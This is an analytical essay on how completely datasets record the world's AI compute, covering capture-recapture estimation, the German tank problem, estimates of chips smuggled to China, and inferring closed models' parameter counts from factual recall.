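Pilz and colleagues give 23% for the cloud company CoreWeave, apparently because they divided by all 250,000 of its chips instead of the 175,000 in their table. For Amazon they give 0% in the table and 10% in the text. The 10% may refer to 20,000-chip clusters that Amazon had announced, which Pilz and colleagues left out because Amazon didn't say whether each was on a single campus. The more serious problem is that the shares vary too widely for the average of about 15% to be a guide to any one company. Three of the eight are at zero and one is at 43%.

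For China, they compared their records with an estimate of the country's total computing capacity by the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). Both columns give 16-bit performance in units of 10^19 operations per second:

| End of year | Recorded | IDC total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 | 7.5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88 | 15.5 | 12% |
| 2022 | 3.46 | 26.0 | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 | 41.7 | 10% |
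| 2024 | 14.6 | 72.5 | 20% |

These percentages are much higher than the coverage of ByteDance, Tencent or the chips Nvidia made for China. One reason is that Pilz and colleagues often know how powerful a Chinese system is but not which chips it contains, so the system appears in the IDC comparison but not in the other two tables.

Their last check was whether the dataset contained a system that could have run each of the 25 largest known training runs. It did for 12 of them. This comparison risked being circular, because they had found some of the systems through reports about AI models. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Inflection-2 and Reka Core, they knew of the system only from reports about the training run. They labelled such cases separately, so a reader can exclude them, which leaves 9 of 25, or 36%. Three of the nine are unconfirmed matches.

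The 36% figure rests on fewer than 25 independent cases, because an observer who has found a developer's main cluster will match several of its models at once. Three of the nine matched models are Llama models, which Meta presumably trained on one or both of the same two clusters. The dataset has a system for only one of OpenAI's four models on the list and for none of Anthropic's three. Still, 36% is well above 10%, which fits the expectation that the largest systems are the easiest to find.

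### Whether the recorded systems represent the rest

Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the recorded performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. They believe the overall distribution is broadly representative despite the low coverage. Their own checks make it possible to test this, because

true share = recorded share × overall coverage ÷ the group's own coverage

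Recorded shares equal true shares if coverage is the same in every country, even if it is low. The IDC comparison puts coverage of China at 20%. If overall coverage is 10%, China's recorded share of 15% implies a true share of 15% × 10 ÷ 20 = 7.5%. If overall coverage is 20%, the true share is also 15%. IDC's total includes some computers too small for the dataset, so coverage of qualifying Chinese systems may be above 20%, which would lower the estimate of China's true share. But IDC may also have missed some capacity, including chips smuggled into the country, which would raise it.

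The choice of unit matters about as much. The recorded American systems were 4.8 times as powerful as the Chinese ones by 16-bit performance, but 7.7 times as powerful in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000). The H100's score is based on 8-bit arithmetic, so a system whose chips don't support 8-bit numbers counts for about half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. Many of the recorded Chinese systems probably use such chips.

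The United States stays far ahead under all of these assumptions. China's exact share is much less certain, as are its changes over time. Its recorded share grew from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, but the authors weren't sure whether this growth was real. The IDC figures show that coverage of China fell slightly during 2021, so better Chinese records can't explain the later part of the rise. Either China was gaining or coverage of other countries got worse.

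Pilz and colleagues are also confident that ownership has shifted from public to private. Companies had less than 40% of recorded performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the data may even understate the shift, because governments are more open about their computers than companies are. That doesn't follow if the difference in openness stayed the same. If a public system was always three times as likely to be on record as a private one, the true private share would have risen from 67% to 92%, which is 25 percentage points instead of 40. The private share rose in either case, but the data would understate the rise only if companies had become more secretive relative to governments.

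It is easy to forget a dataset's coverage problems once it is public. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses a later version of the dataset to report that the United States has 77.6% of "global" 16-bit computing power and China 10.8%, but those are shares of the 482 clusters with a known location and performance.

### From 15% to 46%

Epoch AI's newer database, built from satellite images and permits, began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Epoch AI estimated their capacity at 2.5 million H100 equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. It put the share at about 15%, though the rounded figures give 17%. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

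The number of sites in the database grew more than sixfold, while coverage less than tripled. The first 13 sites held an average of 1.3% of world capacity each, and all 86 held an average of 0.5%. If the missing sites are no larger on average than those in the database, at least a hundred are missing.

Epoch AI's database leaves out some capacity by design. It mostly excludes data centres that opened before 2024, although their chips still count towards the world total. Epoch AI also looks for the largest sites first. Its threshold is lower outside the United States, to make the database more balanced, but most of the sites are still American. Even a perfect search under these rules would therefore find less than 100% of the world's capacity, missing mainly older and smaller sites.

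The interval around 46% runs from 30% to 79%, or 16 points down and 33 points up. It extends further up mostly because the uncertain world total is the denominator. The two sides are much closer as ratios, since 46 is about 1.5 times 30 and 79 is about 1.7 times 46.

Independent errors at individual sites are unlikely to explain a range as wide as 30 to 79%. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates for single sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If 90 sites were similar in size and their errors were independent, the 90% interval for their combined power would be only about 5% either way. Guesses about chip types and a few very large sites would widen that interval, but probably not enough to produce the full range. Most of the uncertainty probably comes from the world total and from mistakes that affect many sites at once, such as assuming that a company installed newer chips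 than it did.

Some of those mistakes also affect the world total. If Epoch AI overestimates how much of Nvidia's revenue came from Blackwell chips, it will overstate both that total and the capacity of many sites. The coverage figure could then be about right even though both estimates are too high.

### When better records look like growth

As researchers find more sites, the capacity on record grows even if nobody installs a chip. The effect is easy to calculate:

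recorded growth = true growth × (coverage at the end ÷ coverage at the start)

In China, for example, the capacity recorded by Pilz and colleagues grew 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold. The records showed twice the true growth because coverage had doubled from 10 to 20%. Pilz and colleagues accurately describe their coverage of China as consistently between 10 and 20%, but coverage can double within that range. Over the previous three years, coverage had fallen from 14 to 10%, so the records understated growth. Recorded capacity grew 4.0-fold and IDC's total 5.6-fold.

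Low coverage isn't the problem here. A dataset that always contained exactly 10% of the world's capacity would give the right growth rate.

The bias would be large for anyone comparing different releases of Epoch AI's database. Its coverage rose from about 17% to 46% between November 2025 and December 2026, which would multiply the recorded capacity by 2.8 even if nothing new were built. Comparing two dates within a single release is safer because when Epoch AI adds a site, it also estimates when each part opened, so the addition can raise the figures for past years too.

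But the rule excluding older data centres still distorts the growth recorded within a release. At the start of 2024, nearly all the world's AI chips were in buildings that the database mostly leaves out. The recorded total therefore starts far too low and grows partly because newer buildings hold a rising share of the chips.

Trends in the largest systems are less vulnerable to missing data. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. They counted only systems that ranked in the top ten when they first became operational, so adding hundreds of small ones would not change the result. It could still be wrong if they became better or worse over time at finding the very largest systems.

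### Chips that are sold but not running

The sales figures count delivered chips, some of which may not be installed for months because their buildings are unfinished. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter, and in a fast-growing market even one quarter's deliveries can be a large share of the total. If sellers delivered 10 million of the world's 20 million H100e in 2025, an average quarter's deliveries would be 12.5% of the total. If those chips weren't yet installed, a site list that covered 46% of delivered capacity would cover 53% of installed capacity.

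The total is also too large because Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. The effect is probably small. Nvidia's computing revenue was about $50 billion in the two years to January 2024 and $213 billion in the next 21 months, and the newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold in those first two years, most of the stock would remain.

The total is also too small because it leaves out chips from several smaller sellers and from companies such as Meta and Microsoft that design some of their own. Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world's stock. If they made up the full 10% and none were at recorded sites, coverage would fall from 46% to 41%.

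Installed chips can also sit idle. Recorded sites' share of the computing actually done would differ from their share of capacity if their chips were busier or idler than chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's figure for average power use covers only the sites in its database, and there is no matching figure for the sites it hasn't found.

### World compute and frontier developers' compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) found that the companies building the most capable models use less than half of the world's AI compute, though Epoch described these estimates as more tentative than its usual data. According to ClawdBytes' summary, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026), OpenAI probably used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

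The later estimates for each developer lead to the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the same five developers, and its central estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.15 million H100e. That is 41% of the world total if the total is 15 million H100e, or 31% if it is 20 million.

An observer can therefore infer very little about these five developers from a coverage figure for the whole world. Suppose the five use 40% of the world's compute and the observer has recorded 46%. Anywhere from 0 to 100% of the five developers' chips could be at recorded sites, because the recorded 46% and the unrecorded 54% are each large enough to include all of them.

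Evidence about particular sites allows a more precise estimate for some developers. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus accounted for 39% of the central estimate of Anthropic's compute, and the Mississippi site could bring that to 56%. These two sites may therefore account for a larger share of Anthropic's compute than the first 13 sites did of the world's. This is to be expected, because the search starts with the largest sites and frontier developers need large sites for training.

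The same calculation isn't possible for every developer. Google's data centres serve Google DeepMind, Google's other products and outside customers, including Anthropic. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's, but public records rarely show which building they are in. Ownership data can't fill the gap either, because in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* a significant minority of the world's chips belongs to an "Other" group outside the main cloud companies, frontier developers and Chinese customers.

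The division of compute can also change quickly. Epoch AI expects that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share over the next few years. Some of that growth could come from renting chips in existing data centres. Satellite images would not show this growth, and coverage of the world's compute would stay the same while coverage of the frontier developers' compute rose or fell.

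## Estimating what is missing from the overlap between lists

Chip sales give researchers a rough total for the world's AI chips, but no seller reports how many AI data centres or frontier models there are. To estimate these numbers, an observer can compare two incomplete lists that different people made. The larger the share of one list that also appears on the other, the fewer items are probably missing from both.

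Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate how many items are missing from all the lists. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. The idea may date back to estimates of human populations in 1662, according to research cited in *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014).

### The two-list estimate

Suppose one researcher has listed 60 AI data centres and another has listed 45, with 30 sites on both lists. Of the 45 sites that the second researcher found, 30 were already on the first list, or two-thirds. If that is typical of all sites, the first list has two-thirds of the total, so the total is 90. With n1 and n2 items on the two lists and m items on both,

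m ÷ n2 ≈ n1 ÷ N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m = 60 × 45 ÷ 30 = 90

The two lists together contain 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 different sites, so coverage by number is 75 ÷ 90 = 83%. Medical researchers often use this method to judge how complete a database is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine such studies of a French hospital database. Their coverage estimates range from 37% for one viral fever to 73% for severe influenza. At least two of the nine list no checks of the method's assumptions.

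The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, because m is the denominator. An overlap that is too small by chance raises the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction removes most of this bias:

N ≈ (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 46 ÷ 31 − 1 ≈ 89.5

The correction makes little difference here but a large one for short lists. For lists of 12 and 9 sites that share only one, the simple formula gives 108 and Chapman's gives 64. If they share none, the simple formula divides by zero, while Chapman's gives 129. With no overlap, though, there is no evidence against a much larger total.

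The standard error of Chapman's estimate is the square root of

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

For the lists of 60 and 45, the standard error is 6.4, so the 90% interval for the total runs from about 79 to 100, which puts coverage between 75% and 95%. This interval allows only for chance in which sites each researcher found.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the population doesn't change between the two lists, that researchers recognise every item that appears on both, that appearing on one list doesn't change an item's chance of appearing on the other, and that all items have the same chance of appearing on a given list (the capture probability). *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study that used Chapman's version, adds that every entry must be a real case and that both lists must define a case the same way.

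AI data centres open all the time, but openings alone do little to distort the estimate. Say 90 sites existed when the first researcher listed 60 of them, and 30 more opened before the second researcher began. If she finds half of all 120 sites, old and new alike, she will have 60, including 30 from the first list. The estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 30 = 120, which is correct for the later date. If sites also close, the estimate will be higher than the true number at either date.

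False entries are more damaging. If 12 of the first researcher's 60 sites are cancelled projects, a colleague working from satellite images can't find them. The real total is then 48 × 45 ÷ 30 = 72, but the formula still gives 90. A list based on electricity demand would have many false entries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a constant load of 10 MW doesn't identify an AI facility. American cryptocurrency miners alone had 137 sites, some as large as 500 MW.

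Missed matches also inflate the estimated total. One researcher might file the Abilene campus under OpenAI, which uses it, and another under the developer Crusoe. If they miss 6 of their 30 matches this way, they will count 81 different sites and estimate a total of 112, which puts coverage at 72% instead of 83%.

If the lists are not independent, the estimate can be wrong in a way that the counts don't reveal. Suppose there are 120 sites and the first researcher lists 60. The second finds 30 sites on her own, half of them on the first list, and the formula correctly gives 60 × 30 ÷ 15 = 120. She then reads the first list and copies 15 sites that she had missed. Her list now has 45 sites and shares 30 with the first, as in the original example, so the estimate falls to 90. The two lists together contain 75 sites, which appears to be 83% of the total (75 ÷ 90) but is only 63% (75 ÷ 120). The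 three counts would be the same if there were 90 sites and the lists were independent. If the researchers had instead divided up the work to avoid duplication, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

Nobody has to copy anything for the estimate to be far too low. Take 40 large sites, which each list catches with probability 0.9, and 160 small ones, which each list catches with probability 0.1. The expected counts are:

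| | Large sites | Small sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| On each list | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| On both lists | 32.4 | 1.6 | 34 |
| On at least one list | 39.6 | 30.4 | 70 |

The estimate is 52 × 52 ÷ 34 ≈ 80. Coverage looks like 88% (70 ÷ 80) when it is 35% (70 ÷ 200). The large sites make up almost the whole overlap, so the formula mainly measures how well the researchers found large sites. In general, with p1 and p2 for a site's capture probabilities on the two lists,

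estimate ÷ truth ≈ (mean p1 × mean p2) ÷ mean of (p1 × p2)

The ratio is below 1 whenever the sites that are easy to find for one researcher are also easy for the other.

Coverage may be much higher by capacity than by number of sites. If each large site has 100,000 H100e and each small one has 5,000, the 70 recorded sites hold 86% of the capacity. The incorrect 88% estimate would then be close to the true share of capacity, but only by coincidence.

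Estimating large and small sites separately would solve the problem in principle, since 36 × 36 ÷ 32.4 = 40 large sites and 16 × 16 ÷ 1.6 = 160 small ones. But the actual overlap among small sites would be a whole number such as 0, 1, 2 or 3. With 16 small sites on each list, Chapman's formula would then give 288, 144, 95 or 71 small sites, respectively. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* attributes its wide margins of error to the same shortage of overlap.

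A better remedy is to make one of the lists a random sample. If the second researcher found a random quarter of all 200 sites, she would have 50, of which 13 would be among the 52 on the first list. The estimate would then be 52 × 50 ÷ 13 = 200, even though the first list favoured large sites. According to Silverman, officials did something similar in 2011 when they used a survey to estimate how many people the British census had missed. For data centres, researchers could choose counties at random and search every satellite image of them, though most counties would probably contain no data centres.

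Even that would miss a site that satellite images can't reveal. If another 100 sites were so well hidden that neither researcher could find them, the three counts and the estimate would stay the same. Capture-recapture can estimate only the number of sites that the researchers had some chance of finding.

### Why lists of data centres depend on each other

Epoch AI gets many of its leads from sources that other researchers also use. It learned of Amazon's Mississippi sites from the New York Times and of a data centre called Goodnight from another tracker, Aterio. OpenAI's Abilene campus was already in Epoch AI's older database. Comparing Epoch AI's current list with Aterio's would count Goodnight as overlap, even though Epoch AI didn't find it independently.

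Finding one site while studying another has a similar effect. Any team looking for Meta's Prometheus would probably notice the same nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites that Epoch AI did. Sites close to a famous one are therefore likely to be on both lists, and isolated sites are likely to be on neither.

Researchers could leave out copied entries if everyone recorded how they found each site. Large sites would still tend to appear on several lists, because they attract more news coverage and are easier to see. All these effects make the estimated total too small and the estimated coverage too high. Lists of models have the same weakness, and a model that its developer has never mentioned has almost no chance of appearing on any public list.

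A search of preprints found no capture-recapture estimate for AI data centres or frontier models, though one may exist elsewhere. In the nearest equivalent, Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with the 25 largest known training runs. They had a match for 9 of the 25, excluding systems they knew of only through the training run. In the two-list formula, m ÷ n2 is the first list's coverage, so 9 ÷ 25 implies coverage of 36%. They estimated their overall coverage at only 10 to 20%. Unequal capture probabilities would explain the difference, because the largest training runs need the largest and most conspicuous systems.

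The usual count of data centres, from *Compute at Scale* (2023), doesn't use overlap. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim added up the sites that big technology companies had reported and checked the result against the industry's electricity use. They estimated there were about 140 data centres above 100 MW worldwide, with a 70% interval of 110 to 225, and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW, with an interval of 225 to 1,100. These figures cover all data centres, not just those for AI. In 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* still used them, adding the ends of the two intervals to get 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW. That range is wider than a 70% interval should be if the two errors are independent. It could still be too low, since Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many company-owned and Chinese sites.

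### What a third list can repair

With three lists, researchers can measure some of the dependence that two lists conceal. Return to the 120 sites and the researcher who copied 15 of them, and call the lists A and B. Now add an independent list C, which catches a third of all sites:

| | On A and B | On A only | On B only | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On C | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Not on C | 20 | 20 | 10 | unknown |

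The top row is complete, so it shows how strongly A and B are connected. The usual measure is the odds ratio, (10 × 15) ÷ (10 × 5) = 3, which would be 1 if A and B were independent. If the connection is equally strong among sites that are not on C, then

(20 × unknown) ÷ (20 × 10) = 3

The unknown number is 30. Adding it to the 90 sites on the three lists gives the correct total of 120.

A log-linear model does the same for any number of lists. It treats the logarithm of each expected count in the table as a sum:

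log(expected count) = baseline + a term for each list the site is on + a term for each pair of those lists

The pair terms represent dependence between lists. Three lists give seven observed counts, enough to estimate a baseline, three list terms and three pair terms. No count is left to test whether the dependence between two lists varies with the third, so researchers normally assume that it doesn't.

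That assumption can fail badly, as Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed with English records of 192,551 people who used heroin or crack cocaine. The records came from drug treatment, arrests and probation, and officials in one service often referred people to another. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured", because a referral provides no evidence about how many users there are. Four models fitted the data perfectly and gave very different totals:

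| Assumption | Missing people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
| The connection between any two lists doesn't depend on the third | 734,500 | 927,000 |

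The usual assumption gives the highest total, more than three times the previously published estimate. That total would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, a rate experts considered infeasible. Adding prison records as a fourth list raised the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million.

Jones and colleagues also simulated two populations of 200,000 with different patterns of referral. Applied to their published counts, the usual three-list formula gives about 174,000 for one population and 307,000 for the other, so whether the estimate is too low or too high depends on who refers people to whom. A tip from one data-centre tracker to another is also a referral. To choose the right model, researchers would need to know which groups passed sites to each other, and they can't work that out from the counts alone.

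### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao's formula gives a minimum for the number missing when some items are harder to find than others. Let t be the number of lists, f1 the number of items on exactly one list and f2 the number on exactly two. If the lists are independent and similar in length,

number missing ≥ (t − 1) ÷ t × f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Items that only one researcher found are a better guide to what is missing than items that several found, which are mostly easy to find. The formula would give the number missing if every item were equally likely to be found. If some are harder to find than others, the missing items are harder to find than even those on only one list, and the true number missing is higher than the formula's estimate. Good-Turing estimates of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind also rely on items seen only once.

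For the 40 large and 160 small sites, two lists give f1 = 36 and f2 = 34. The formula adds 36² ÷ (4 × 34) ≈ 10 to the 70 recorded sites, for a minimum of 80. This is the same number as before, but "at least 80" is true while "about 80" is badly wrong. More lists with the same capture probabilities bring the minimum closer to the truth:

| Number of lists | Sites recorded | Chao's minimum | True total |
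|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 200 |
| 3 | 83 | 121 | 200 |
| 5 | 106 | 198 | 200 |

Copying between lists lowers the minimum, which remains valid but becomes less informative. Missed matches are more serious because an item that appears on two lists is counted as two items, each on one list. This raises f1 and lowers f2, which can push the minimum above the true total.

### Modern slavery in the UK

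The British government used the overlap between lists to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery, in work that informed the Modern Slavery Act 2015. For 2013, the National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, the police together with the National Crime Agency, other government bodies, and the public.

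His model estimated a total of about 11,300, with a 95% interval from 9,918 to 13,046. The agency's coverage was therefore between 21% and 28%. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) presented the estimate to a wider audience.

Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, and the estimate of more than 8,000 unknown victims depended on which lists those 221 shared. Silverman started with a model that treated the lists as independent. He then added terms for dependence between pairs of lists, each time choosing the one that most improved the fit, and stopped when further terms no longer helped. He kept terms for six of the ten possible pairs. Local authorities' cases were more likely than others to be known to charities or the police, perhaps because these organisations refer people to each other. Cases reported by the public were less likely to be known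 to the police, charities or government bodies. Leaving out the public's reports changed the estimate only slightly.

Chao's formula gives a minimum of about 14,600 for the same data, or 13,400 in a version that allows for lists of different lengths. Both are above Silverman's interval. In his model, part of the small overlap is due to organisations that don't share cases, whereas in Chao's formula all of it counts as evidence of more missing victims.

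Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues argued in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019) that multiple systems estimation, another name for capture-recapture with several lists, was unreliable for this purpose. Vincent, Bales and colleagues replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020) that the critics had misunderstood the method. Silverman's own later work supports some caution. Five lists allow 1,024 combinations of pair terms, and he reported in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020) that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers. Another way of choosing a model might select one of those. In ONS's *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), he called the original estimate "always tentative".

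Nobody has a true count that could settle the dispute. The Rights Lab's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Methods Scoping Review* lists British estimates, made by various methods, that range from 10,000 to 136,000. Reviewers in Policing Insight thought the 2014 estimate followed standard principles most closely, but they wanted a new one, partly because more offences now count as modern slavery.

### German tanks and their serial numbers

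During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German arms production from a single sample, and officials later checked the results against German records. Their method relied on serial numbers. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards and analysts see a random sample of k of them, the highest number M is probably a little below the total. A good estimate adds the average gap between the observed numbers:

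N ≈ M + M ÷ k − 1

If the highest of five captured serial numbers is 170, the estimate is 170 + 34 − 1 = 203.

Real serial numbers were not always consecutive. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts in London worked with about 1,200 tank chassis numbers. The Germans changed tank designs often and began each new model at a fresh block of 100, leaving the end of the previous block unused. The analysts' sample had too few numbers from the upper parts of the blocks, and they used this shortage to estimate how much of each block was unused. Gearbox numbers were easier to work with because they ran in one or two unbroken series.

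For monthly tank production, the serial numbers gave far better estimates than other Allied intelligence did:

| Month | Tanks built, by German records | Estimated from serial numbers | Estimated by other intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 (39% too high) | 1,000 (8.2 times the true number) |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 (10% too low) | 1,550 (5.7 times) |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 (4% too low) | 1,550 (4.5 times) |

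Before the Normandy landings, analysts examined the wheels of two Panther tanks to work out how many moulds the tyre makers had. From this they estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month. Records later showed that the number was 276.

The analysts also had to deal with unequal capture probabilities. Aircraft tyres were 15% of German tyre production but almost 60% of the sample, because many came from planes shot down over Britain. Only three companies made them, so the analysts could treat them separately from truck tyres.

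Several estimates failed. Field teams neglected assault guns (one collector had a reputation for favoring Panther tanks), and the analysts underestimated assault gun production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943. Separate estimates from the guns' serial numbers had indicated the true level, but the analysts didn't adopt them.

The first estimate of the number of V-2 rockets was 670, but the true figure was 1,900. The estimate was too low because early test rockets had their own number series and never landed in Britain or Belgium. For the V-1 flying bomb, analysts counted components and inferred that Germany had built 18,000 in June and July 1944. The real number was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had delayed final assembly. Someone who uses chip deliveries to estimate how many computers are running could also overcount if the buildings to house them are late.

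### Chips smuggled to China

The United States bans exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, so smugglers have reason to keep their shipments off every list. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. The estimate combines evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains (diversion) with evidence about sales inside China (resale).

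The known diversion cases total about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for most of it. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the Supermicro equipment and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips reached China.

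Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the known cases to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI then multiplies by roughly 0.8, because some allegations may be wrong, and divides by the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists have detected, for which its central guess is 25%:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same calculation gives 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI gives the range for the detection rate as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note.

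To estimate how many smuggled chips are resold, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, give 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which implies a total of 144,000 smuggled chips. Its full resale model, which also covers 2025 and converts chips to H100e, has a median of 700,000 H100e.

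This estimate uses two kinds of evidence about the same chips, but it is not capture-recapture, because Epoch AI doesn't know how much the two overlap. Reporters found more than $1 billion of smuggled servers on sale in China in 2025, about 44,000 H100e, and some may have been the servers in the Supermicro case. Suppose investigators could trace them all and found that 11,000 H100e came from known diversion cases. The estimated detection rate would then be 11 ÷ 44 = 25%, based on evidence instead of analogy. It would probably still be too high, because large operations are easier to notice both when the chips are diverted and when they are sold.

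Without the overlap, Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of the total and averages them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is smaller for the combined interval than for either original, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are largely independent. Journalists supplied much of the evidence for both, so the estimates probably share some errors.

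Agreement with earlier estimates is also weaker support than it appears, because they share a source. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the 2024 total at about 136,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000, but Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales in 2024 from the think tank's work. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e in total also started from the think tank's work.

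Customs records offer a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the value per unit of compute was the same as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e. This calculation doesn't require a guess about how many smugglers get caught, but it covers only one route, and some of the difference could have causes other than smuggling.

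## Using open-weight models to test estimates about closed ones

Researchers can check some estimates about AI models against the true figures, which nobody can do for estimates of smuggled chips. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An observer can therefore estimate the model's size from outside, as if it were closed, and then compare the estimate with the count. The open model serves as a proxy system, one with known properties that stands in for one whose properties are hidden. Researchers can also create a proxy themselves, for instance by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, but for size and training compute they rely on published models.

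The observer starts with something measurable in both open and closed models, such as a test score, and fits a line relating it to size or training compute across many open models. To find the typical error, the observer leaves some open models out of the fit and predicts their values. The observer then measures a closed model and reads its size or training compute off the line. This assumes that closed models fall on the same line as open ones, which no test on open models can confirm. Epoch AI's cooling model relies on a similar assumption, that undisclosed data centres resemble the disclosed ones.

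### An error that no test on open models reveals

Suppose an observer predicts the sizes of held-out open models, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations, so the 90% range extends in each direction by a factor of

10^(1.645 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1

A closed model with an estimated 1 trillion parameters could then have anywhere from 320 billion to 3.1 trillion.

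Suppose that closed developers have better training data, so their models score like open models that are larger by 0.2 on the same scale. This inflates every estimate for a closed model by a factor of 10^0.2 ≈ 1.6, and the best estimate for this one should have been 630 billion. Tests on open models can't reveal the problem, because none of those models had the better data. The stated 90% range would contain the true size only about 83% of the time, and nearly all the misses would be overestimates. Averaging the estimates for 25 closed models would shrink the 90% range for random errors to a factor of about 1.26 but leave the 1.6-fold overestimate unchanged.

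### Parameter count from factual recall

A model can't work out the year a small museum opened the way it can work out a sum. It must have stored the fact in its parameters, which have limited room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites research that puts the limit at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that correctly answers more questions about obscure facts should therefore have more parameters.

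Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada), and removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. He then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so its estimated size is 10^((0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159) ≈ 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. Each additional percentage point raises the estimate by 16%, and five points double it.

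The line explains 91% of the variation in the open models' scores (R² = 0.91). When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90% range was a factor of 3.2 each way, close to the hypothetical example.

Recall of obscure facts is a better guide to a model's size than ordinary benchmark scores. Among 30 open models, size explained 90% of the variation in Li's factual recall scores but only 52% of the variation on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA scores also rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size, while factual recall barely changed. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar but weaker relation between recall and size, with an R² of 0.79 across 16 models.

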